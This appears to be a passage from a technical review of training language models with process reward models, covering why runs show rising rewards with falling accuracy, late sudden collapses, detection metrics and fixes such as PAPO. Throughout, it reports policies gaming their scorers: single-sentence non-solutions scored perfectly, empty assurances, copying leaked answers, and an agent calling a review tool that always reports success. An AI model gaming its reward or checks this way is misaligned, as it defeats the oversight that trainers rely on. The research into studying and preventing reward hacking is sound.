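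Choudhury also tried to detect the problem without measuring success, which takes a lot of resources to do throughout training. He trained several PRMs, each on a different part of the data, and used them to score the policy as it changed. If some of the scores had stopped rising, that could have served as a warning, but they all rose. PRMs trained the same way on the same policy's rollouts probably make many of the same mistakes.

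### Near-perfect scores and almost no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues' training experiment produced much wider gaps. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only PRM scores as the reward. With a Skywork PRM of 1.5 billion parameters, the mean score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the mean score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The figures in the paper's abstract, rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%, combine the two runs.

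The Skywork run shows that a PRM's scores can rise a long way without any progress on the problems, but it doesn't show that the policy lost accuracy it would otherwise have gained. Tiwari and colleagues trained only with the two PRMs, so there is no outcome-only run to compare. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem, and such a small model could solve hardly any at the start. If it had a 1% chance on each problem, all eight rollouts in a group would be wrong about 92% of the time, and it would have learned very little even from an outcome reward.

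In the Qwen run, the responses are better evidence of reward hacking than the gap between reward and accuracy, because the PRM gave the maximum score to a single sentence that promised a solution but didn't contain one.

Tiwari and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain in the Skywork run came from style. They used GPT-4o to reword the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, then rescored them.

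| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style.

The estimate lacks a control, because the researchers did not also reword the untrained policy's solutions. Some of the drop may come from the rewording itself, although in their earlier tests rewording ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average. The other 57% remained after rewording, but rewording would also preserve extra steps, invented intermediate results or an elaborate method that doesn't work. Since accuracy stayed near zero, there is little reason to count this remainder as better reasoning.

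### What the mean score is made of

Every rollout is either right or wrong, so the mean score depends on accuracy in a simple way:

mean score = accuracy × mean score of right rollouts + (1 − accuracy) × mean score of wrong rollouts

The mean reward can rise because the policy answers correctly more often, because correct rollouts score higher, or because incorrect rollouts score higher. The table shows a hypothetical starting point and three ways training might continue from it.

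| | Start | Hacking | Harmless rise | Real progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mean score of right rollouts | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Mean score of wrong rollouts | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Mean score of all rollouts | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Right minus wrong | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

In the hacking example, accuracy falls by 10 points while the mean score rises by 0.27. Nearly all of that rise comes from wrong rollouts, whose average score doubles. The PRM now scores right rollouts only 0.05 above wrong ones, so training on its scores only weakly favors right answers.

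The gap also widens in the harmless example, because the mean score rises by 0.12 with no change in accuracy. But right and wrong rollouts gain similar amounts, and the difference between their scores grows slightly. Since GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, any increase shared by all rollouts on a problem cancels out.

Scores can also rise because the reasoning has improved. Ye and colleagues used Claude to check responses that Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated before training, and it classified the reasoning as flawed in 26% of those with a correct answer. A good PRM should give such solutions low scores. If training replaced them with sound solutions to the same problems, the mean score would rise and accuracy would stay the same.

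The last column shows why real progress may barely move the mean score. Accuracy rises by 20 points but the mean score by only 0.08, because turning a wrong rollout into a right one adds just the 0.40 that separates their scores. As long as those two scores stay fixed, the mean score follows from accuracy:

expected mean score = 0.45 + 0.40 × accuracy

Perfect accuracy would give a mean score of 0.85, so a higher mean must involve a change in how the PRM scores right or wrong rollouts. In the hacking example, the expected mean is 0.61 and the actual mean is 0.92, an excess of 0.31. The excess in the harmless example is 0.12. Subtracting the expected mean removes the effect of accuracy, but a developer still needs the difference between the scores of right and wrong rollouts to tell whether the PRM is failing.

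### Comparing rollouts on the same problem

The difference in average PRM score between right and wrong rollouts can be misleading if it combines easy and hard problems. Suppose a PRM gives every rollout 0.9 on an easy problem and 0.3 on a hard one, whether or not the answer is right. The policy solves the easy problem 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. Across both problems, right rollouts average 0.84 and wrong ones 0.36, a difference of 0.48. But within each problem, right and wrong rollouts get the same score, so the scores would give GRPO no training signal, because GRPO compares rollouts only within a problem.

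How large a difference is also depends on how much the scores vary. A simple alternative is to pair right and wrong rollouts on the same problem and measure how often the right one scores higher. Guessing would give 50%. If the scores of right and wrong rollouts each have a roughly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the right rollout scores higher in over 99% of pairs when the means differ by 0.40, and in about 64% when they differ by 0.05. This percentage doesn't depend on the PRM's scale, so developers can compare it across PRMs.

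Researchers need to repeat the check during training, because good results on the starting model's solutions don't guarantee a safe reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared two PRMs trained from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from labels marking the first error in each solution, and the other learned without labels, from the base model's estimates of where that error was.

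When the PRMs chose the best of eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.0% with the labelled PRM and 60.1% with the unlabelled one. When they served as rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run with the labelled PRM collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, while the run with the unlabelled one finished without signs of hacking. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, both PRMs led to hacking before training ended.

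Choosing the best of eight compares rollouts on the same problem, but it covers only the kinds of solution the policy writes before training on the reward changes it. The test was also too coarse to separate the PRMs. All ten scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while a perfect chooser would have scored 69.1%.

The same-problem check requires known answers, and developers often use a PRM because they lack them. A random sample of problems with answers would be enough. In the mixed runs by Cheng and colleagues, about 800 problems had answers. At eight rollouts each, they would supply about 6,400 rollouts per pass for checking the PRM. Only problems with both right and wrong rollouts can supply pairs to compare, so the check becomes unreliable when the policy solves nearly all of the problems or nearly none. The AIME runs by Tiwari and colleagues would have supplied hardly any pairs.

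### When the accuracy curve is misleading

Training accuracy can be far higher than the policy's real ability. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems whose prompts contained the answer, disguised as a problem ID. The reward came from a verifier, not a PRM. After training, the model answered 67.9% of test problems correctly when the prompt contained the disguised answer.

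To find out how often the model was really solving the problem, the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one and counted only the responses that stayed correct. By this measure, accuracy was 5.7%, compared with 48.4% for the same model trained on clean prompts. If a PRM's scores had risen during this run, they would have risen together with training accuracy, and the gap between reward and accuracy could have looked small while the policy learned to copy the answer.

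Multiple-choice questions can have the same effect without a leak, because a model can guess. On AR-LSAT, a set of logic questions from a law school admission test, Wang, Pham and colleagues found that training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. Accuracy on held-out problems would reveal this failure, but it reveals the failure with leaked answers only if the held-out prompts don't contain the hint.

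The verifier can also make mistakes. If it rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − r) + (1 − true accuracy) × w

If a policy has a true accuracy of 50% and the verifier rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, measured accuracy is 46%. If the policy then begins to format its answers in a way the verifier often can't read, and the share of rejected right answers rises to 40%, measured accuracy drops to 31%. This looks like hacking, although the policy is as good at mathematics as before. If the verifier starts to accept more wrong answers, that pushes measured accuracy up and can hide a real gap.

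Even with a perfect verifier, a right answer can rest on bad reasoning. Ye and colleagues express this with an approximate formula, which assumes that valid reasoning always leads to the right answer:

accuracy = v + ε · (1 − v)

Suppose v is the share of rollouts with valid reasoning, and ε is the chance that invalid reasoning still produces the right answer. If v is 0.40 and ε is 0.10, accuracy is 46%. If the policy gets better at guessing and ε increases to 0.25, accuracy rises to 55% with no improvement in reasoning. The reward from a PRM that gives high scores to fluent but invalid solutions would rise too.

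In the runs by Ye and colleagues, flawed reasoning behind right answers seems to have become less common. Claude found it in 26% of the right answers before training and in 8% after GRPO with the outcome reward. The two figures come from different samples of problems, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Claude was also told to count skipped steps as flaws, so some of the 26% may have been incomplete explanations rather than mistakes.

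### Length, entropy and unfinished responses

Other measurements can help explain why a gap is widening. Ye and colleagues plotted response length and entropy while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. As it falls toward zero, rollouts on the same problem vary less, until the policy writes nearly the same text each time.

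When Ye and colleagues trained with Blend, the common mixed reward they used as a baseline, entropy dropped quickly towards zero and response length grew uncontrollably. They conclude that the policy was raising its average score with wordy, repetitive steps. Their own method, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), uses the PRM only to select rollouts for training. With PROF, entropy declined gradually and the growth in length stayed under control.

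Very low entropy is a problem in itself, because it leaves GRPO with few differences between rollouts to learn from. But a fall in entropy isn't enough to diagnose hacking, since entropy also fell in the successful PROF run.

The number of steps is no easier to interpret, because an increase accompanied both the best result and one of the worst. PROF led to solutions with more steps and an average accuracy of 51.7%. When Ye and colleagues instead selected rollouts by step count, the count rose and then suddenly dropped, and average accuracy was 47.6%, below the 49.9% of ordinary GRPO. Hacking can also make responses shorter, as in the run that ended with the model answering every problem in a single sentence.

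Correcting for response length does not necessarily prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a term to the training objective to offset the advantage of longer responses. The term changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Developers should also track how many responses reach the length limit, which was 4,096 tokens for Ye and colleagues. A response that stops before its final answer counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was good. Suppose 60% of finished responses are right. If the share of unfinished responses grows from 5% to 40%, overall accuracy falls from 57% to 36%, although the policy does just as well when it finishes. The film-editing agent that Zhao and colleagues trained lost much of its score this way. Measuring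 accuracy separately for finished responses helps to show whether unfinished responses caused the drop, though the policy may be finishing mostly easier problems.

Counting repeated sentences can show whether the extra length is filler. This works less well if the program that counts them also affects the reward, because the policy can then learn to vary its wording, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' work.

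These surface measurements are unlikely to catch a policy that copies a leaked answer. Wang, Pham and colleagues found no clear difference between hacked and honest responses in the number of characters, words or sentences. Their detector uses gradients, the changes to the model's parameters that would make a given response more likely. It groups responses with similar gradients, and a person then inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the hacking.

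On programming problems with leaked answers, this gradient detector had an F1 score of about 80%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A language model that read the responses for signs of hacking scored about 10%. On the maths problems, the gradient detector became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacked, because its grouping method tends to produce groups of similar size. It works best early in training, before most responses are hacked. The tests used only rewards from verifiers, so they didn't measure how well it detects a policy that is exploiting a PRM.

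## Why do many runs fail late and suddenly?

Many runs with a learned reward improve for hundreds of training steps, then lose much of their accuracy within a hundred steps. The failure may come late because the policy needs time to move away from the kinds of response that the scorer learned to judge. It can be sudden because a rare, high-scoring response spreads quickly once the policy starts to sample it. In runs with a mixed reward, the verifier's signal also weakens as the policy improves, which may give the PRM's errors more influence.

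### Four runs that failed late

Two of the clearest cases are Cheng and colleagues' runs with PURE, their method based on the minimum rule. One used only process rewards. The other added verifier rewards on a tenth of the problems but doubled the process rewards.

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 maths problems. In one run, the whole reward came from a rubric judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which read each response alongside a reference solution and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1.

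In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked a language model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward, instead of a PRM's score. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, judged its own solutions to GSM8K problems this way.

| Run | Before the failure | The failure | Reward during the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
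| Cheng and colleagues, process rewards only | Stable for more than 200 steps | Right answers drop sharply at step 270 | Rises |
| Cheng and colleagues, mixed reward with doubled process rewards | No collapse for 360 steps | Repetitive "right" answers appear at step 361 and training collapses by step 365 | Falls |
| Tan and colleagues, rubric judge only | 44.0% on OlympiadBench by step 300, then ever longer responses | After step 600, accuracy falls from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps | Rises to its maximum |
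| Rentschler and Roberts, self-evaluation only | Accuracy climbs from about 30% to over 90%, then levels off | Accuracy falls sharply long after levelling off | Rises |

Accuracy fell slowly between the end of the early gains and the crash, although Tan and colleagues say it stagnated. When the crash began, accuracy was already down to 29.6%, about a third below its peak.

Late in the self-evaluation run, the solutions contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four different models. This made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late.

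### The policy moves beyond what the scorer can judge

A scorer that is reliable on the starting policy's responses can be unreliable on what the policy writes later. Tan and colleagues had three people grade 500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Base, their starting model, and compared the majority grade with the judge's. The two agreed on 91.2% of all solutions and on 94.6% of the 332 with right answers, which implies about 85% agreement on the 168 with wrong answers, where a generous grade does the most harm.

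That is a fairly good judge, but the longest quarter of those solutions averaged only 1,508 tokens. When the model was trained on the judge's scores alone, its responses grew to about 6,500 tokens. The judge had a limit of 8,192 tokens for the instructions, the problem, the reference solution, the response and its analysis. Very long responses therefore left little space for the analysis, although the paper reports no test of whether this affected the scores.

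The content of the responses also changed. One test problem is to find all positive integers n such that n² + 1 divides n! + 1. Tan and colleagues sampled three responses from the policy after its collapse. Each began with a genuine attempt, then switched after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens to the same unrelated exercise about two vectors and gave that exercise's answer, 2. The starting model had solved the original problem in all three samples. The appended exercise resembles the matrix problem in the *ScalePRM* runs, even though this judge was given a reference solution.

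Cheng and colleagues give a similar explanation for their run's collapse at step 365. They think their PRM could have learned to penalise endless repetition, but its training data contained no such text. *JarvisEvo* (2025) reports a comparable late failure in a photo-editing agent. It attributes the failure to a fixed reward model, whose scores matched real editing quality less and less as training went on.

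In the main runs by Rentschler and Roberts, the evaluator shared the policy's parameters and changed with every update, yet the late collapse still happened. This is only partial evidence against the view that a fixed scorer is the whole problem, because the evaluator's parameters changed without any training on correct labels for the new kinds of response.

Drift explains why runs fail late better than it explains why they fail suddenly. The policy changes only a little with each update, so the scorer should become less reliable gradually. There must be another reason that training can break down in five updates.

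### Rare failures multiply once the policy samples them

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that appears in a rollout. Tan and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses per batch, so an exploit that occurs in 1 in 10,000 responses would appear about once every ten batches. When it appears in a group of eight and the other seven responses score zero, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size.

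The growth that follows can be steady and still look sudden. Suppose that the odds of the exploit, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else, start at one in a million and double every ten steps:

| Training step | Share of rollouts with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 150 | 3% |
| 200 | 51% |
| 250 | 97% |

For the first 150 steps, the exploit has almost no effect on average accuracy. It then takes over within 100 steps, although its growth rate never changes. Real runs are less regular, because when a very rare response first appears in a batch depends on chance, but the same curve would fit runs in which accuracy holds steady for a long time and then crashes.

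Tan and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which an overlong wrong response gets a score above zero, which can give it a positive advantage within its group. The policy then writes more such responses, and the judge mistakenly accepts more of them. In their run, length rose first, accuracy crashed later, and the reward reached its maximum, which is the order the loop would produce. They did not test whether interrupting the loop would prevent the crash.

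*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did make that test, but with a different training method. In on-policy distillation, a "student" model writes responses and a "teacher" model supplies a probability for each token. The paper shows that this amounts to reinforcement learning with the teacher's log-probabilities as rewards. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the teacher was Qwen3-4B.

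| Responses to AIME problems | Cut off at the length limit (%) | Severely repetitive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Student before training | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after training | 99.4 | 38.0 |

Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by how strongly the teacher's scores favoured them. The top tenth were much longer and more repetitive than the rest, and almost none were correct. The teacher hardly ever wrote such text but scored it highly, and training then made it common. The quality of the student's writing collapsed, although its accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%.

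They next excluded every response that hit the length limit from the updates, keeping the same teacher and training data. Cut-off responses at first became more common, much as in the original run, but then the student recovered. Its average accuracy on four tests was 13.24%, compared with 10.16% without the change. A student first trained on worked solutions rarely wrote the bad responses and never collapsed. These two experiments are good evidence that reinforcing the bad responses caused the collapse. They also show that a policy can collapse without drifting far, because the bad responses were already there before training.

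With a faulty verifier, the same process can be very quick. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56.2% of the test answers that the verifier accepted were wrong before training. After GRPO training on 320 sampled responses, 97.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, and the share of all answers that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same changes.

The growth can also take longer. *Learning to Present* (2026) trained an agent to make slides, with a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step. One tool for reviewing the slides always reported success, and the agent ended up calling almost nothing else. This collapse had begun by steps 300 to 349 and was complete from step 500.

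Cheng and colleagues describe a run that collapsed at step 365. Wrong responses had been longer and more repetitive than correct ones well before then, without harming the run. But no correct response was highly repetitive or cut off until step 361. After that, the verifier was rewarding repetition, and the run collapsed within five updates.

Cheng and colleagues blame these false positives, but the verifier's mistake is probably not the whole cause. Training still collapsed when the researchers stopped rewarding correct answers that a program flagged as repetitive. The policy's switch to near-synonyms is one reason, but the PRM's failure to penalise repetition may be another. The PRM scored all 512 responses in each batch, whereas the verifier could reward only about 50, because only a tenth of the problems had known answers.

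### How a few known answers slow the spread

An exploit spreads only if it raises the reward on average. Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answer to some training problems before asking whether the policy's answer was right. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended run when they provided answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they provided answers for 1%.

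Their logarithmic reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose that empty assurances raise the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99. The reward rises by

log 0.99 − log 0.90 ≈ 0.095

If the evaluator can identify the correct answer and detect that the response is wrong, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.001. With a log-probability reward, that response would score about 6.9 lower than a right answer at 0.99, which cancels more than 70 small gains. With these invented numbers, the exploit would still raise the average reward slightly if the evaluator could identify 1% of the answers, but would lower it sharply at 10%. The same percentages might have less effect under a reward that runs from 0 to 1, where a rejection lowers the reward by at most 1.

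### The outcome signal fades

As a policy improves, more of its GRPO groups contain only right answers. Under an outcome reward, all the answers in such a group score the same, so they have zero advantage and add nothing to the update. Tan and colleagues found that the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during outcome-only training of Qwen2.5-7B.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this loss does not show up in the usual curves, because training loss and accuracy look stable while the updates become ineffective. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) also reports that advantages moved towards zero during GRPO training of agents that operate phone apps, most strongly in groups where nearly every rollout succeeded.

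A process reward changes what happens in these groups. Suppose that all eight answers are right, and the PRM scores four responses 0.90 and four 0.92. The mean score is 0.91 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are

(0.90 − 0.91) / 0.01 = −1 and (0.92 − 0.91) / 0.01 = +1

Adding 1 to every reward for a right answer changes neither result, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. In a group with four right and four wrong answers and only an outcome reward, the advantages are also +1 and −1. A difference of 0.02 in PRM score therefore moves the policy as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) states the general rule that when a group has only two reward values, the advantages depend on how many rollouts get each value, not on how far apart the values are.

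The same 0.02 difference in PRM score has much less influence when a group contains both right and wrong answers. The table uses a mixed reward, which is the PRM score plus 1 for a right answer. In each group, half of the right responses and half of any wrong ones have a PRM score of 0.90, and the others have 0.92.

| Group | Standard deviation of the rewards | Change in advantage from a 0.02 higher PRM score |
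|---|---|---|
| Four right, four wrong | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Eight right | 0.01 | 2.00 |

The PRM's small preference counts fifty times as much in the second group, and such groups become more common as training goes on. If the higher-scoring responses in them are merely wordier, a growing share of the data pushes the policy towards wordiness at full strength.

### Does the fading signal cause late failures?

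This effect may drive late instability in runs with a mixed reward, but that is an inference. None of these studies compares two such runs that differ only in whether GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Related experiments make the inference plausible. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a learned reward as true quality plus random error. When the true differences within a group are small compared with the error, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that error into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses with a learned reward, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free.

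*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) found a similar problem in training a model to recommend items. The reward was an average over up to 40 people's choices. In what the paper describes as a worst case, dividing by the group's standard deviation could give one person's choice the weight of all 40. One run diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally.

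The effect is also limited, because if wordiness starts to produce wrong answers, groups will again contain both right and wrong responses, and the outcome reward will again outweigh a 0.02 difference in PRM score. Fading outcome rewards should therefore change the policy's style before they do much damage to its accuracy. This limit is weaker if the process reward is large enough to compete with the outcome reward even in mixed groups.

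Control runs by Tan and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They kept the outcome reward, gave each right answer a random extra score, and normalised these scores among the right answers in each group. The random scores carried no information but still produced full-sized policy updates. They also tried response length as the extra score. The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench.

| Extra score | Best accuracy (%) | Accuracy at step 1090 (%) |
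|---|---|---|
| None (outcome reward only) | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Random, three levels, right answers only | 42.4 | 37.4 |
| Random, five levels, right answers only | 42.9 | 38.5 |
| Length, right answers only | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Length, all answers | 43.1 | 1.7 |

Random scores among right answers lowered accuracy late in training but did not cause a crash. Accuracy crashed only when wrong answers could earn credit for length too. The judge's real scores, applied only to right answers, kept raising accuracy, so large advantages among right answers are not harmful in themselves. These controls also added scores in groups that had some wrong answers and at least two right ones, so they don't isolate the groups in which the outcome signal has vanished.

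Another run by Tan and colleagues counts against the inference. They multiplied the outcome reward by the judge's score and used GRPO's ordinary normalisation. In groups with only right answers, any difference in the judge's scores would have produced full-sized advantages, yet accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. But this judge could give only three scores, so the scores of two right answers could not differ by as little as 0.02. A PRM with a continuous scale might behave worse.

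Some late failures need another explanation. Runs with only process rewards have no outcome signal that could fade. Neither Cheng and colleagues, who used RLOO, nor Rentschler and Roberts, who subtracted only the group mean, divided by the standard deviation in the runs that failed. Summing step scores, which made training collapse at step 25, can break a run long before any signal has faded. When Cheng and colleagues tried GRPO with their mixed reward, dividing each part by its own standard deviation, it performed much like their other algorithms.

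A better test would be to train the same policy with the same PRM and mixed reward, with and without the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes removing the division, which makes each rollout's advantage its reward minus the group mean. A third version could keep the division but remove the process reward from groups with only right answers. If the inference is correct, both changes should delay or prevent the failure. Each version would need several runs, because the timing of a collapse may depend on when a rare response first appears.

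### Accuracy can also decline without a process reward

Outcome-only training can also get worse late in a run. In the main comparison by Tan and colleagues, accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 46.3% at step 750 to 43.0% at step 1090. The peak looks somewhat higher than it was because it is the best of about a hundred results, taken every ten steps. In the table of control runs, the same decline is only 2 points. Three other variants of GRPO also levelled off or declined after about step 700, so the pattern is probably real.

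Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to the fading outcome signal. That explains why accuracy stops rising but not why it falls, because a rollout with zero advantage does not push the policy in any direction. The fall may come from the remaining groups, because an update based on half as many informative rollouts is noisier. These runs also had no penalty on policy drift.

*ProRetrieval* (2026) found a larger late decline in a model that writes search programs. With GRPO, the model's score peaked at 0.809 at step 300, began to fall after step 550 and had dropped sharply by step 1,200. *ProRetrieval* attributes the decline to programs that exploited loopholes in the reward. With DAPO, the score reached almost the same peak and stayed there. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that skips groups with identical rewards and sets different limits on upward and downward changes in probability. Because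 it makes both modifications at once, the comparison doesn't show which one helped. On a second dataset, of emails, training was stable with both methods.

A late decline alone does not show that a PRM or a judge is at fault, because outcome-only training can also decline. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, outcome-only training lost about 3 points, while training on the judge's scores alone lost more than 40, so the cause of the smaller decline cannot account for the larger one.

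### Gradual hacking and sudden collapse

In gradual hacking, the reward keeps rising while accuracy gradually declines over many updates. For example, the process reward of the film-editing agent trained by Zhao and colleagues kept rising while its outcome scores declined after update 30. The rubric-judge run showed the same pattern between steps 300 and 600.

A sudden collapse can be the last stage of the same process. When the rubric-judge run crashed, its reward rose to the maximum, so the policy was still improving by the judge's standard. One would expect such a crash if a high-reward kind of response spread from a minority of rollouts to nearly all of them.

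The collapse at step 365 was different. Cheng and colleagues report that rewards fell along with accuracy, and a policy that loses reward is no longer hacking successfully. Hacking may have started the repetition, but the updates then pushed the policy into text that earned less reward even under the flawed model. Developers can tell these cases apart by recording reward and accuracy at every update and checking whether reward rises or falls during the few updates in which accuracy drops.

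### What early stopping can and cannot do

Early stopping means ending a run, or going back to a saved copy of the policy, before accuracy falls. It works well against a sudden collapse if the copies are frequent enough. Cheng and colleagues saved one every 50 steps, so their copy from step 350 would come 11 steps before the first repetitive correct answers.

The training signals may not reveal that a run has failed. The reward rose during three of the four failures in the first table. In the distillation experiments by Cui and colleagues, the training loss converged as smoothly in the collapsed run as in a successful one. Early stopping therefore depends on accuracy on held-out problems with known answers, or on another measure that the scorer does not influence.

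Stopping a run before accuracy falls also cannot recover the progress that a better reward would have produced. If Tan and colleagues had stopped the rubric-judge run at its reported high point of 44.0%, the policy would still have been less accurate than the outcome-only policy at step 750. A copy saved before the fall may already show early signs of the problem, such as longer responses or a few successful exploits, that barely affect average accuracy.

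Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping early avoids the collapse but does not fix the underlying weakness. If training resumes from the saved copy with the same scorer, the same kinds of response will still earn high rewards when the policy samples them.

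## Which ways of using a process reward keep training stable?

Training with a process reward has been most stable when high scores for reasoning could not make up for a wrong answer. Some methods score the reasoning only in right answers, and others use the PRM only when every answer is wrong. A PRM can also select the rollouts to train on without adding anything to the reward. Developers can lower the weight of the process reward during a run, or change the scorer. Most of these methods would also work alongside Clip, Delta or the minimum rule, which limit how much reward extra steps can add.

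### Rewarding reasoning only in right answers

The simplest way to make the reward depend on correctness is to multiply the process reward by the outcome reward. A wrong answer then gets zero, however highly the judge rates its reasoning. Tan and colleagues tried this with their rubric judge, which gives a response 0, 0.5 or 1. The product prevented the collapse they had seen with the judge's score alone. Qwen2.5-7B reached 46.7% on OlympiadBench, compared with 46.3% for outcome-only training, a gain of only about three problems out of 674.

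Their own method, Process-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), calculates two advantages and adds them:

total advantage = outcome advantage + process advantage

The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO one, calculated over all rollouts on the problem. For a correct rollout, the process advantage is its judge score minus the mean score of the correct rollouts, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. The process advantage is zero for wrong rollouts, and for a correct rollout that is the only correct one in its group.

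The table shows the advantages for two groups of eight rollouts. In the mixed group, four answers are wrong, two are right with a judge score of 1, and two are right with a score of 0.5. In the other group, all eight answers are right, four with a score of 1 and four with a score of 0.5.

| Rollout | Outcome only | Product of rewards | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed group: right, judge score 1 | +1.00 | +1.51 | +2.00 |
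| Mixed group: right, judge score 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Mixed group: wrong | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| All right: judge score 1 | 0.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| All right: judge score 0.5 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, 5 points above outcome-only training. On the same test, its gains over outcome-only training were 3.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 5.5 for a 14-billion-parameter one and 5.2 for SmolLM3-3B, which is from a different model family. Each figure is an average over three seeds, and the gains are several times larger than the variation between seeds. Accuracy with PAPO kept rising late in the run, when accuracy with outcome-only training had begun to decline.

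The difference between 46.7% and 51.3% probably comes from groups with both right and wrong answers, where PAPO separates good and mediocre right answers by 2.0 and the product of the rewards separates them by only 1.2. Halving PAPO's process advantage lowered accuracy by about 3 points, which also suggests that the strength of this signal matters. Tan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to groups with only right answers, where outcome-only training has no signal. PAPO did reduce the share of rollouts with zero advantage late in training from 69% to about 44%. But the table shows that the product gives exactly the same advantages as PAPO in groups with only right answers, and it gained almost nothing.

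PAPO prevents the exploit that ended the judge-only run, because an overlong wrong response can no longer earn extra reward from the judge's mistake. But the policy can still raise its reward by writing correct answers in whatever style the judge scores highest.

### Is PAPO safe when its judge is wrong?

The judge's errors matter most when its scores barely differ. Suppose all eight answers are right, but the judge gives seven of them 1 and the last one 0.5. The last answer gets an advantage of −2.65, so it is penalized as heavily as a single wrong answer among seven right ones under ordinary GRPO.

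In a mixed group of eight, a right answer always has a higher total than the wrong ones, but sometimes only slightly. With five right answers, the lowest possible total for a right one is −1.22, compared with −1.29 for a wrong one. In larger groups the order can reverse. With sixteen rollouts, half of them right, one right answer scored below the other seven gets +1 − 2.65 = −1.65, while the wrong answers get −1. Tan and colleagues used groups of eight, so a developer who doubles the group size could lose this protection.

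In their comparison with human graders, the judge disagreed with the graders' majority on 5.4% of right answers. If such errors were independent, about 36% of groups with eight right answers would contain at least one. Errors in random directions mostly waste updates. Accuracy did not crash even when random scores replaced the judge entirely, though it fell late in training.

A consistent preference is more dangerous, because every update pushes the policy in the same direction. The checks for this are encouraging but limited. Agreement with the graders was between 94.0% and 95.2% for short, medium and long correct answers. Swapping the order of the reference solution and the response left 98.2% of scores unchanged. But the longest quarter of the correct answers averaged about 1,500 tokens, while the policy trained with PAPO came to write responses of about 4,600. Nobody graded a sample of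 these later responses, which would be needed to tell whether the judge is still reliable.

The coarse scale also helps. The judge gave the top score to 245 of the 332 right answers in the check, so many groups have no differences to magnify. A PRM with a continuous scale would produce small differences for PAPO to magnify in almost every group. PAPO's formula sets a minimum for the standard deviation, but only to avoid dividing by zero. Raising that minimum would shrink the effect of tiny differences. The paper separately tested changes to the group size, the process weight and the judge, but not to this minimum. Tan and colleagues say the method still needs testing with learned reward models.

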